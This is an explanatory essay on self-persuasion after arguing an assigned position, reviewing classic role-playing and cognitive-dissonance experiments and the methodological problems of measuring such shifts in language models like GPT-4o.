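# Self-persuasion after arguing an assigned position, in people and in language models

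## What it means to be persuaded by one's own argument, and how it is measured

Self-persuasion is a change in someone's own view that comes from producing an argument. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees is asked in a survey whether her university should raise them, and she marks 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Two weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated session, she reads that a university committee is considering a rise, already has enough arguments against it, and wants students to write only arguments in favour, whatever their own opinion. She has five minutes, and writes that higher fees could pay for better laboratories, smaller classes and more scholarships. She then answers the survey question again and marks 4. The move from 2 to 4 is self-persuasion if writing the arguments caused it.

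The student is invented, but Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) set the same task for real students in 19 countries in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They trace the method to work that the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King published in 1954. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) used it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with essays about Vladimir Putin instead of tuition fees. Whether "persuaded" describes both the student and the model depends on what a "view" is and how to measure a change in it.

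Studies of people usually measure attitudes. In the handbook chapter *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of how good or bad something is. Beliefs, feelings and memories all contribute to that evaluation but are distinct from it. The student could come to believe that a fee rise would improve the laboratories and still dislike the rise as much as before. Researchers therefore sometimes ask about both beliefs and attitudes. *Self-Persuasion*, an *American Economic Review* paper on debating competitions, describes people as persuading themselves of a position's "factual and moral superiority", and a person could change their view of the facts without changing their moral view.

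Psychologists also disagree about whether people store attitudes or construct them each time someone asks. Tormala and Rucker describe the general consensus as being that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them, though they allow that some attitudes may be constructed afresh. If the student constructs her answer on the spot, her 4 may reflect the three arguments for the rise that come to mind most easily, and she may well be back at 2 by next week. If she had a stored judgement, the 4 could mean that writing the essay has changed it. A single rating taken minutes after the essay is consistent with either explanation.

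An *assigned position* is a side of a question that someone else tells the speaker or writer to argue. It may match her own opinion, as when a debater draws by lot the side she would have picked. Arguing for a position she rejected beforehand is *counter-attitudinal advocacy*. *Induced compliance* is an experimental method in which researchers get people to act or argue against their attitude and then measure that attitude.

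Self-persuasion differs from ordinary persuasion, where the message comes from someone else and the listener can weigh the speaker's expertise or motives along with the reasons. In the tuition task, the committee assigns the student a side without claiming that the rise is a good idea, and she has to find the reasons herself. Part of any shift could still come from new information, because a student might take the request as a hint that the university leans towards the rise, or the researcher might hand out a sheet of ready-made arguments. To credit the shift to the arguing, a researcher needs a comparison with people who had the same information and did not argue.

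### The shared design

Most of the experiments have four parts: an initial attitude rating, an assigned argument, a later rating and a control group. Many published studies, however, omit the initial rating and rely on the later one alone.

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns students to two groups and has both write in favour of the fee rise. The researcher reminds students in the *high-choice* group that taking part is voluntary, but just tells those in the *low-choice* group to begin. Afterwards, the high-choice group averages 3.4 on the nine-point scale and the low-choice group averages 2.6. If the groups are large, random assignment makes it likely that their average attitudes were similar before writing, so the researcher can reasonably conclude that the difference in choice produced the 0.8-point gap.

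The researcher can't conclude that anyone moved towards the essay, because the same later ratings could have arisen in two ways. If both groups started at 2.6, the high-choice writers moved up by 0.8 and the low-choice writers did not change, which is self-persuasion. But if both groups started at 3.4, the high-choice writers did not change, and the low-choice writers came to dislike the fee rise more because they were annoyed at receiving an order, a reaction psychologists call *reactance*. Vaidis and colleagues think this second possibility is unlikely, but they point out that research on induced compliance has often inferred change from group differences of this kind without measuring change in any one person.

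Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by having students rate their view on the same question beforehand. Without this prior rating, researchers can only guess that the argument was "counter-attitudinal", because they don't know whether the student already opposed the assigned position. The rating also lets them test whether people who start further from the assigned position move further.

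A study with a prior rating also needs a control group, because ratings can change for reasons other than the arguing. The university may have announced a budget crisis between the two ratings, for example. And if the researcher recruited only students with extreme first ratings, some will give more moderate second ratings anyway, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. Both effects also occur in the control group, so the researcher can subtract its average change from that of the students who argued.

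The control group determines what the experiment measures. Comparing high-choice with low-choice writers isolates the effect of choice but doesn't measure the effect of arguing itself, because both groups have argued against their own view. Measuring that effect requires a control group that wrote about something else, such as other topics the committee might look into. Vaidis and colleagues avoid using a control group that argues against the fee rise, since writing in favour of one's own attitude may strengthen it. The difference between the groups would then combine one group's movement towards the rise with the other's movement away from it.

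### Cues about the expected answer

Asking participants for a rating before they argue, as well as after, can show them that the researcher expects a change. The psychiatrist Orne (1962) remarked in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that even the dullest student will realise this when given the same test twice with some treatment in between. Orne called the sum of such cues the *demand characteristics* of an experiment. These cues include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the order of the tasks.

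Cues matter because people who volunteer for experiments tend to be very cooperative. In Orne's example, acquaintances who were asked to do five push-ups as a favour wanted to know why, while those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment typically wanted to know where. Such subjects care whether the study succeeds and want to be what Orne calls a "good subject". So the tuition student may mark 4 because she senses that it is the useful answer, even though her opinion of the fee rise hasn't changed. She need not be lying, since Orne thought that people play this role largely without being conscious of it. He also suspected that cues work best when they aren't obvious, because a subject who sees plainly what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that she errs in the other direction.

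Orne held that every experiment has such cues, but researchers can weaken them. They can ask the prior question weeks earlier, among questions about other student topics. They can make sure the person running the session doesn't know which essay each student is writing. Afterwards they can ask students what they thought the study was about. Orne warned, however, of a "pact of ignorance", because a subject who admits to having guessed the purpose spoils her own data, and the experimenter would rather not hear it.

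Some control groups guard better than others against cues about which attitude is wanted. Students who wrote about other topics had no hint that anyone wanted them to favor higher tuition, so a difference in attitude between them and the students who wrote about tuition could partly reflect that hint. High-choice and low-choice writers both had the hint, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to it, unless telling students they are free to choose is itself a cue.

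### Effect size

Studies use different scales, so a shift of 0.8 points means little by itself. Researchers usually convert it into an effect size, most often Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for two separate groups:

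$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_1-1)SD_1^2 + (n_2-1)SD_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}}$$

Here the *M*s are the group means, the *SD*s are the standard deviations and the *n*s are the numbers of people. The denominator combines the two standard deviations into one pooled value. In the tuition example the means were 3.4 and 2.6. If both groups have a standard deviation of 2, the pooled value is also 2, and *d* is (3.4 − 2.6) / 2 = 0.4, which means the group means differ by 0.4 standard deviations.

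By convention, a *d* of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but Lakens calls these values arbitrary and advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature. He also describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If ratings follow a bell curve, that chance is about 61% for a *d* of 0.4, compared with 50% when there is no effect.

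Researchers also use *d* for the change within one group between a first and a second rating, and they may then divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes. People who start high tend to stay high, so the changes often vary less than the ratings do. If the two ratings each have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 1.26. The same 0.8-point shift then gives a *d* of 0.63 instead of the 0.4 obtained by dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings. A reader comparing two studies needs to know which version each one used.

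The other problem with *d* is that it grows when the spread shrinks. If the means stay at 3.4 and 2.6 while the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.4, *d* rises from 0.4 to 2. A spread that narrow would be odd among students but is quite possible with a language model.

### Language models as subjects

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at each step. In a chat, it usually holds the instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies.

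When a researcher asks a model to write an essay and then, in the same conversation, to rate the essay's subject, the model computes the rating from input that includes the whole essay, whereas a student has to rely on her memory of what she wrote. *Context carry-over* is the influence of text already in a conversation on what a model writes next. Through it, a favourable essay could raise the rating even if the model has not been persuaded. Lehr and colleagues call this a "context window effect" and treat it as a rival explanation that their experiment has to address.

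The model stores what it learned in training in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. Ordinary conversation does not change them, so the essay has no effect on a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains nothing of the earlier one. Some chat products save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations as text in the context window. A company can also train a model further on old transcripts, which changes its weights.

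This makes a baseline rating easier to get than it is with people. A rating given earlier in the same conversation would stay in the context and could influence the later one, so the researcher can instead ask the same model for a rating in a fresh context, without any essay. The student can't be copied, so her rating can't be compared with that of an identical person who didn't write the essay.

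Independent observations are harder to get from a language model than from people. To get a group of 150, a researcher typically runs one model 150 times. The runs differ because the program picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it departs from the most probable choice. But all the runs share the same weights, whereas 150 students differ in the upbringing and finances that shape their views on fees. Running the model repeatedly is closer to asking one person the same question 150 times and erasing her memory after each answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that counting such answers as independent observations raises the risk of false positives, and advises researchers to plan around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the total number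 of answers.

The narrow spread makes *d* larger, because *d* divides the shift by the standard deviation. If a model gives the same answer every time, the standard deviation is zero and *d* is undefined. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) discusses this problem and names temperature as one of its causes. The experimenter sets the temperature, and so partly controls the denominator of *d*. As above, a *d* of 2 from a model and a *d* of 0.4 from students could come from the same shift on the rating scale, so any comparison of the two should also report the shift in scale points.

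Demand characteristics also apply to language models. A prompt that asks for a flattering essay and then a rating contains cues about the expected answer, and the model's training text may well include accounts of the original experiments on people.

For these reasons, it is safer to speak of a model's *stated evaluation*, the rating or opinion it gives when asked, than of its belief. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that a measure may pick up surface-level language production when the claim is about a psychological capacity. A model's rating of Putin on a seven-point scale is language production, and calling it a belief assumes that it is also something more. Researchers also measure people's attitudes mostly with rating scales, and people may improvise some of their answers too. But a student who has an attitude keeps it when she leaves the laboratory, and a researcher can ask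 her again the next week. A model in a fresh context has only its weights and the new prompt.

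## Improvised and scripted speeches: the Yale role-playing experiments

A student who spends five minutes writing an essay in favour of higher fees has to think about the case for them, but reading somebody else's essay for five minutes might have changed her view just as much. In *The Influence of Role-Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), Janis and King of Yale University compared arguing for a position with passive exposure to the arguments. "Role-playing" here means acting the part of someone who holds the assigned view. Janis and King had noticed that debaters who had to take a side they disagreed with often changed their opinions. They also knew of a 1921 article by G. C. Myers, which described how soldiers' morale improved when they took an Army course in public speaking.

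Students met in small groups. Each gave a talk from an outline on one of three topics and listened to talks on the other two. All three topics were forecasts: the number of commercial cinemas still in business three years later, the size of that year's meat supply, and the date of a cure for the common cold. The students had given their own estimates on a questionnaire about a month earlier.

*Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* (Joseph, 1970) reports that speakers changed their estimates significantly more than the passive group on the cinemas and the meat supply. On the cold cure, both groups changed by about the same amount, but among people whose estimates changed, speaking tended to increase confidence. Joseph doesn't give the size of the significant differences, so the advantage of speaking could have been large or quite modest. The cold-cure result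 also shows that passive exposure can be persuasive, and that the experiment measured what speaking added to it.

Accounts of the experiment differ on what the passive group did. Joseph says they read the arguments to themselves, while Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, say they heard the speech. If they heard it, they may have gotten a weaker case than the speaker, who had the full outline, because a nervous student talking from an outline may skip some of its points. Some of the speaker's extra change could then come from seeing points the listeners never heard.

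The choice of topics also limits the result. An estimate of how many cinemas will close is a belief about a fact, and most students probably had little attachment to theirs. Other researchers soon tested topics that people felt more strongly about. In a 1957 experiment that Joseph reviews, Frances Culbertson had some people act out a discussion of how to ease tensions as Black families moved into a neighbourhood, while others watched. Every part favoured integration. The players became more favourable to integration than the observers did. Culbertson measured their attitudes seven to ten days later, so the difference can't be due to what was on their minds just after the scene.

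O. J. Harvey and G. D. Beverly studied students at a small Southern college affiliated with the Church of Christ, assuming they would strongly oppose alcohol. All the students first received a speech in favour of allowing its sale under narrow conditions. About half then rated their attitudes immediately, while the other half first wrote down, in private, the best arguments for alcohol they could think of. Joseph reports that the writers moved further towards the speech's position. They had no audience, so the effect can't require addressing other people. But the writers also spent longer on the subject, and being asked for pro-alcohol arguments gave them a fairly strong hint about which answer the experimenter wanted.

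### Improvising against reading aloud

The speakers in the 1954 experiment differed from the passive group in at least two ways. They had to put an argument together from an outline, and they performed it in front of others, which may have made them satisfied with their performance and therefore with the position. King and Janis tried to separate these two factors in a second experiment, published in 1956. They gave three equivalent groups of students the same script, which predicted that the armed forces would soon draft them and keep them a year longer than current draftees. One group read the script silently, a second read it aloud, and a third read it silently and then gave an improvised talk.

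Students who read aloud were much more satisfied with their performance than students who improvised, but Joseph reports that only the improvisers showed a significant increase in acceptance of the script. If satisfaction had caused the change, the readers should have shown the larger increase. King and Janis concluded that the change depended on how much a person had to improvise.

The Yale explanation was that improvisers changed more because they rehearsed the case and thought up new arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith accepted that improvisers had changed more, but called the evidence for this explanation "not altogether conclusive". One reason for caution is that the improvisers both read the script and gave a talk, so they spent more time with the message than students who only read it.

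An experiment by W. A. Scott in 1957 also makes it harder to rule out satisfaction as an explanation. Scott had 72 students debate against their own opinions on universal military training, night hours for women students and the de-emphasis of football. He then announced the results of a supposed audience vote, whose winners he had chosen beforehand. Joseph reports that the winners moved towards the side they had argued, while the losers, and a control group who hadn't debated, showed no significant change. If producing the arguments were enough, the losers should have moved as well. Feeling that one has read a script well may differ from hearing that one's arguments won. A winner has some reason to think his arguments were good, and also believes that the audience liked hearing them from him.

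The advantage of improvising has replicated poorly. Stanley and Klausmeier failed to repeat the King and Janis result in 1957, even after separating their subjects by age, sex and initial opinion. Jansen and Stolurow (1962) found that people who improvised changed less than people who imitated someone else's improvisation. Philip Zimbardo collected these failures in a 1965 paper that Joseph quotes, and added his own finding that the quality of a subject's improvisation was unrelated to how much that subject's attitude changed. He thought researchers should look instead at how much effort people put into persuading.

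### Why producing an argument might persuade its author

By the end of the 1960s the results were mixed, but Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, judged that the most recent studies favoured role-playing. He cited Janis and Mann's work on smokers and an experiment he had published with Stuart Albert in 1968 as evidence that people accept a message more readily when they deliver it than when they passively receive it. Two other studies had found that role-playing also produces longer-lasting change. He thought the reasons were poorly understood and listed five candidates, four of them from a 1953 book by Carl Hovland, Janis and Harold Kelley.

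According to the *biased scanning* account, someone who agrees to argue that many cinemas will close becomes temporarily motivated to find reasons why they will. She searches her memory for families buying television sets, but not for reasons why people might keep going out. When she then gives her own estimate, the reasons she has just found come to mind first, so she judges from a lopsided sample. Greenwald associates the idea with two 1965 papers, one by Alan Elms and Janis and the other by Janis and Gilmore. The account implies that her opinion should change more if something makes her search more wholeheartedly. A generous payment might do that and so produce more change, whereas dissonance theory predicts that a larger reward will produce less.

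The second candidate, which Greenwald calls selective learning, is that the speaker remembers the arguments better than a listener does because she has to use them and so pays closer attention to them. This could happen even if she took every argument from the outline. If this explanation is right, the people who recall most of the assigned case should change their opinions most.

A third possibility is that people trust arguments more when they regard them as their own. A listener can wonder whether a speaker knows anything about meat production or has something to gain, but she is less likely to have these doubts about a thought that seems to be her own. This would explain why reading aloud had so little effect in 1956, since the readers knew that somebody else had written the script. But it fits badly with Jansen and Stolurow's finding that imitators changed more than improvisers.

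People may also tailor the argument to themselves. A speaker who privately thinks that cinemas will survive knows why she thinks so, and can address those reasons in her talk. If so, a speech should persuade its author more than it persuades other people who hear it. Janis and King found roughly this on two of their topics, but the other three accounts predict it too, so an experiment that compares only speakers with listeners can't distinguish between the four. The fifth candidate, dissonance, is the idea that the discomfort or effort of arguing against one's own view pushes people to change it.

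### The effect of expecting to argue

Greenwald suspected that some of the change in opinion happens before anyone starts to speak. He recruited psychology students at Ohio State University for a study of "expository writing" and asked whether a college education should be general (the liberal arts) or specialised (preparation for a career). He then arbitrarily assigned each student a side to defend in an essay. The students next judged a set of statements for and against each kind of education, then gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 20, with higher numbers favouring specialised education. The study ended there, before anyone wrote the essay.

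In a preliminary version with 66 students, the assignment strongly affected how students judged the statements. On an index from −12 to +12, students who expected to argue for specialised education averaged 3.79, and those who expected to argue for general education averaged −3.72. Greenwald worried that his instructions had partly caused this. He had told students to consider how relevant each statement was to their essay, so some may have marked a statement as valid because they could use it, and others may have guessed what he was looking for.

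For the main experiment he therefore told 50 new students to judge each statement on its objective merits, whichever side it supported. The judgement index now ran from −10 to +10. It rose when a student accepted a statement favouring specialised education or rejected one favouring general education, and fell when the student did the opposite.

| Student's own position | Side the student expected to argue | Judgement of the statements (−10 to +10) | Final opinion (0 to 20) |
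|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | −3.87 | 6.87 |
| General | Specialised | 0.00 | 10.15 |
| Specialised | General | 1.70 | 13.10 |
| Specialised | Specialised | 4.08 | 14.08 |

Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the others. Students who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many statements from each side. They stopped favouring their own side without developing the bias towards the assigned side that one might have expected from biased scanning. Greenwald concluded that counter-attitudinal role-playing may work largely because it gets people to consider opposing information without their usual bias.

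The assignment affected these judgements less than in the preliminary version, which he took as a sign that cues about the expected answer had inflated the earlier result. The effect on final opinions didn't shrink. Among students with the same initial position, the assignment made a difference of about 2 points on average in both experiments (*d* of about 0.5 in the preliminary version and 0.6 in the main one).

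It is less clear who moved, because at the start students had only ticked the side they thought had more merit. Among students who favoured general education, those who expected to argue for specialised education ended at 10.15, near the middle of the scale, and the others ended at 6.87. The first group may have moved towards the assigned side, or the second may have become more extreme while preparing to defend what they already thought. Alvar Elbing's 1967 study, which Joseph also reviews, suggests that both can happen. People whose role matched their attitude tended to become more extreme, and people whose role opposed it tended to become more moderate.

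Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, notes that the even-handedness disappeared in Greenwald's later work when students read the opposing material just before they learned which side they would argue. So the assignment seems to change how people take in arguments they haven't yet considered, but to do little to make them reconsider arguments they have just read. If the improvisers in the 1956 experiment already knew, while reading the draft script, that they would have to speak for it, they may have read it more openly than the other groups did. Some of their change in opinion might have come before the talk.

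### Counter-arguing and the importance of the issue

Several of these researchers thought that arguing for the other side weakens a person's resistance to it. King and Janis suggested in 1956 that improvising might reduce the "internal responses" that usually interfere with persuasion, such as doubts about the source and objections to the message. Janis and Leon Mann offered a similar explanation for the results of a 1965 experiment in which young women who smoked played a patient whose doctor tells her she has lung cancer. The comparison group listened to a recording of such a session. Joseph reports that playing the part had a significantly greater effect on both smoking habits and attitudes. The women's task was to live through a frightening scene rather than to argue for a position. Janis and Mann thought that the scene broke through a smoker's defences, so that she could no longer treat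 cancer as something that happens to other people.

Little drew a testable prediction from the idea of lowered resistance. He started from a 1970 experiment in which Osterhouse and Brock had people listen to a speech for higher tuition fees while calling out the flashes on a panel of lights. The most distracted listeners produced the fewest counter-arguments and were more favourable to the increase. Little reasoned that improvising a speech should also be distracting, because someone busy putting together the case for a position has less attention left for objecting to it. Improvisers should therefore counter-argue less than people reading a script and, as a result, change their opinions more.

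Little ran two experiments, and neither came out as he had predicted. In the first, students either improvised a speech against their own attitude or read the material. Some heard their own voice 0.42 seconds late, a delay meant to make the task harder. In the second, they either improvised a letter or read, and some had instructions to counter-argue. In both experiments, improvisers tended to produce more counter-arguments than readers, and overall they didn't change their attitudes more. This counts against the distraction idea. It also fits poorly with biased scanning, since someone who searches only one side of a question shouldn't produce extra counter-arguments. Little also checked whether recall of the material, satisfaction with the performance or the wish to justify one's effort could explain the attitude changes he did see. None of them could, so his data don't support the memory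 account.

There were two exceptions. With the delayed voice, men counter-argued less and changed more, as predicted, but women did the reverse. This is weak evidence of a sex difference, because Little had not predicted one and the pattern comes from one experiment. The other exception was in the second experiment. Among students explicitly told to counter-argue, those who improvised the letter changed more than those who read it, although the two groups produced similar numbers of counter-arguments. Without the instructions, improvising had no advantage. Permission to object, Little suggested, may have made the study's sponsor look less manipulative, and role-playing may have its extra effect only when people think the sponsor means well.

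His measure of counter-arguing also has problems. He thought some of the differences came from cues about what he wanted, and that he had failed to distinguish people's ability to counter-argue from their motivation. Someone who has just had to argue against her own opinion may be both able to object and keen to make her real view clear. Her objections would then be a reaction to the task, and counting them afterwards would poorly measure what she was thinking while she spoke.

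*Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* (Sarup, 1981) found a different condition on the effect, the importance of the issue. The study compared improvised role-playing, passive exposure and a control group on one issue of high importance and one of low importance. Improvising produced more change than passive exposure only on the important issue. The Yale results of 1954 are hard to reconcile with one possible explanation, that people have more objections ready on a question they care about, so arguing the other side has more resistance to remove. In those results, speaking had an advantage on the number of cinemas and the supply of meat but none on a cure for the common cold.

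## Small payments and free choice: the dissonance experiments

On the biased scanning account, a bigger payment should change opinions more. Herbert Kelman tested this in 1953 and found that a larger reward changed opinions less than a smaller one. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith thought his data settled little. Some of Kelman's subjects never made the statement he was rewarding, and more of them made it when the reward was larger, so he was comparing different kinds of people. But his result fitted a theory that Festinger published in 1957, and Festinger and Carlsmith designed an experiment at Stanford University to test that theory under better conditions.

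### One dollar or twenty

Seventy-one male students from an introductory psychology course signed up for a study called "Measures of Performance". Each man spent an hour on two tasks meant to bore everyone equally. For the first half-hour, he used one hand to put 12 spools on a tray, empty it and fill it again. For the second, he turned 48 square pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and made notes, but only for show.

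Afterwards he told each man, falsely, that the study compared people who started the tasks knowing nothing about them with people who had first heard a hired student praise the tasks. Men in the control group then waited a few minutes. With the others, the experimenter became hesitant and embarrassed. He said that the hired student had phoned to cancel and that the next participant, a woman, was already waiting, and he asked the man to take over. The job was to tell her that the tasks were enjoyable and exciting, and to stay on call for future sessions. The experimenter offered some men one dollar for this and others twenty. The woman, who in fact worked for the researchers, mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the men assured her that it was very interesting.

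An interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in then asked him for ratings. The students believed the interviewer worked on a separate project, in which the psychology department was evaluating all its experiments.

| Group (20 men each) | Were the tasks enjoyable? (−5 to +5) | Would you take part in a similar experiment? (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| One dollar | +1.35 | +1.20 |
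| Twenty dollars | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The one-dollar men rated the tasks 1.4 points higher than the twenty-dollar men did. A gap that large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time if payment made no difference, and the reported test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.7. On the second question the gaps were just as wide, but the answers varied more and the gaps weren't statistically significant by the usual standard. The interviewer also asked how much the men had learned about their own abilities, which the lie didn't concern. The groups hardly differed on that question, so the one-dollar men weren't simply more positive about everything.

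Nobody rated the tasks before telling the lie, so the result depends on random assignment having made the groups alike, but Festinger and Carlsmith then dropped 11 of the 71 men. Five suspected the real purpose. Two told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to praise it, three refused the job, and one demanded her phone number to explain things later. Seven of the eleven came from the one-dollar group, four from the twenty-dollar group and none from the control group. A man who won't tell the lie, or wants to take it back, probably still thinks the tasks are dull, and the one-dollar group lost more men of this kind. Festinger and Carlsmith's complaint about Kelman therefore also applies to their own experiment, on a smaller scale. If all eleven felt about the tasks as the control group did, putting them back would lower the one-dollar average to about 0.9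 and shrink the gap between the paid groups from 1.4 points to 1.0.

### Why less pay might persuade more

Festinger's theory is about cognitions, the things a person knows or believes about himself and his surroundings. A student who found the pegs dull and then told a stranger they were fun has two cognitions that don't fit together. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort that is supposed to follow. In his popular article *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger compared it to hunger, because a person in dissonance looks for a way to make his beliefs and acts agree, just as a hungry person looks for food.

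The man also knows that he received money, and this does fit with what he said. Festinger and Carlsmith described the total dissonance as a function of a ratio:

$$\text{dissonance} = f\!\left(\frac{D}{D + C}\right)$$

*D* is the sum of everything that conflicts with his making the statement, and *C* is the sum of everything that supports it, including rewards and threats. As an invented example, if *D* is 6 and *C* is 2 for one dollar and 12 for twenty, the ratio *D*/(*D* + *C*) is 0.75 for the one-dollar man and 0.33 for the twenty-dollar man. Dissonance should be greatest when the payment is only just enough to get him to agree. He can't take back the lie, but he can decide that the pegs weren't so bad. He could also decide that the lie served important research. The one-dollar men did rate the experiment's scientific value somewhat higher than the twenty-dollar men did, though the difference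 was not quite significant.

An incentive account predicts the reverse, that larger payments change opinions more. Twenty dollars should make a man search harder for good things about the peg-turning task. Payment may also act as a reinforcement, because he enjoys getting it and some of the pleasure attaches to the opinion he expressed to earn it.

Festinger and Carlsmith could check the first of these ideas because they had secretly recorded the conversations. Two raters, who didn't know the payments, scored how strongly and persuasively each man praised the tasks and how much of the conversation he spent on them. The twenty-dollar men scored slightly higher on all five measures, so the one-dollar men hadn't persuaded themselves by arguing better. But each man spent only about two minutes passing on points from a sheet, whereas the Yale improvisers had to build a case. The recordings therefore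 provide little evidence about whether building a case persuades the person who builds it.

### Payment and the freedom to refuse

Essay experiments soon produced evidence for both predictions. In a study Arthur Cohen published in 1962, Yale students wrote in favour of the New Haven police, and those paid least ended up with the best opinion of them. Milton Rosenberg reported the opposite in 1965, with better-paid students changing their attitudes more. His students also wrote against their own views, but one researcher offered the payment and another, who seemed unconnected, measured the attitude.

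Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude in attitude change*, suspected that Rosenberg had accidentally made it hard for his students to refuse. The students had committed themselves to helping before they learned the pay. In Festinger's terms, a student who has already promised to write the essay needs no further reason to write it.

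To test this, they varied the payment and the freedom to decline separately. Forty students wrote essays in favour of a ban on certain speakers, for 50 cents or $2.50, and another 13 gave their opinion without writing anything. Kuru (2011), in a slide summary that bears the paper's title, gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 (against the ban) to 7 (for it):

| | 50 cents | $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
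| **Free to decline** | 2.96 | 1.64 |
| **Not free to decline** | 1.66 | 2.34 |

The students who wrote nothing averaged 1.71. Among students who were free to decline, those offered the smaller payment gave ratings 1.32 points higher on average than those offered the larger one. Among students who weren't free to decline, those given the smaller payment averaged 0.68 points lower. Averaged across both choice conditions, the ratings were 2.31 for the small payment and 1.99 for the large one, so ignoring choice could have led a researcher to conclude that money hardly matters. Even the highest group average, 2.96, was below the midpoint of 4, so the writers in that group were less opposed to the ban than the others but still didn't support it.

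The second experiment followed Rosenberg's procedure closely, with 50 students and essays in favour of universities acting *in loco parentis*, as a parent would. Students who committed before hearing the fee averaged 2.68 for 50 cents and 3.46 for $2.50, where higher numbers mean closer agreement with the essay's position. The researchers then changed the procedure so that students were still free to refuse after hearing the fee. These students averaged 3.64 for 50 cents and 2.72 for $2.50. The control group averaged 2.56.

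These results made perceived choice the standard *moderator* in this research, meaning a condition that determines whether a cause has its effect, or in which direction. Perceived choice had explained why competent researchers kept getting opposite results. It also suggested a simpler experiment. Being ordered to write an essay gives people a reason for writing it, much as a large fee does, so researchers can vary only the choice and keep payment out of the experiment. Vaidis and colleagues describe later studies that took this approach.

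Being publicly tied to a statement also seems to matter, as well as having chosen to make it. In 1966 Carlsmith, Barry Collins and Robert Helmreich found that small payments changed attitudes more when people told the lie face to face, while large payments changed them more when people wrote an anonymous essay. Two years later Helmreich and Collins found a similar reversal when they compared videos that identified the speaker with anonymous audio recordings. Linder, Cooper and Jones had only about ten writers for each combination of payment and choice, so their averages are rough.

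### How experimenters create a feeling of choice

The method works only if people feel free to refuse but agree anyway. If many refuse, those left in the high-choice group will be the ones who minded least, and they can't be fairly compared with the low-choice group. Experimenters therefore tell people they are free to refuse but arrange the situation so that they agree. In the Stanford experiment, the experimenter told any man who hesitated that it would take only a few minutes. Only 3 of the 51 men refused.

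Croyle and Cooper printed the wording of their instructions in *Dissonance Arousal* (1983). They recruited 30 Princeton men who had said in a survey that they opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. The experimenter said that a university committee was collecting arguments on both sides and asked for strong, forceful ones in favour of the ban. High-choice students were then told that taking part was "completely voluntary", that the researchers would appreciate their help, and that the decision was up to them. They also signed a form saying they would get $2.50 whether they wrote or not. Low-choice students were simply told to start writing on a signal.

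On a 31-point scale of how free they had felt to decline, high-choice writers averaged 21.0 and low-choice writers 9.9. The wording did change how free the students felt, but even the high-choice group felt moderately free at best. This is unsurprising, since the students had already agreed to come, the experimenter was standing there with the form, and, as Orne observed, people who volunteer for experiments tend to do what the experimenter asks.

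High-choice writers' attitudes moved 7.2 points towards the ban, compared with 2.5 for low-choice writers. This is weak evidence because each group had only ten men, and the 2024 replication in 39 laboratories did not reproduce the difference. The groups also differed in more than choice, since only the high-choice men signed their names and ticked a box to say whether the committee could have their arguments. This could have made them feel more committed to the essay or more worried about its effects.

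### Is there any discomfort?

In the dissonance experiments described so far, researchers inferred the discomfort from the change of opinion it is supposed to cause. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, tested for it separately. They had 77 male first-year students take a pill in what seemed to be an unrelated study, then write an essay against their own views, with either high or low choice about writing it. Some students believed the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would have no side effects.

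If writing the essay makes people uneasy, those who expect the pill to make them tense can attribute the feeling to the pill and have no need to change their minds. When students expected no side effects, high-choice writers changed their minds more than low-choice writers, as usual. As predicted, this difference almost disappeared when students thought the pill would make them tense. It grew when they thought the pill would relax them, presumably because unease despite a relaxing pill feels serious. What students were told about the pill did not change the essay, the arguments or their freedom to refuse, so these results are hard to explain without some kind of felt tension.

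Later work used real drugs. Croyle and Cooper describe a 1978 experiment in which Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves gave some people an amphetamine and others a sedative, but told everyone that the pill was inactive. Among high-choice writers, the amphetamine increased attitude change and the sedative reduced it. Low-choice writers on the amphetamine also moved towards the position they had argued, as if the drug had supplied the tension that their situation lacked. But an amphetamine could also make people write more energetically, and that in itself might persuade them.

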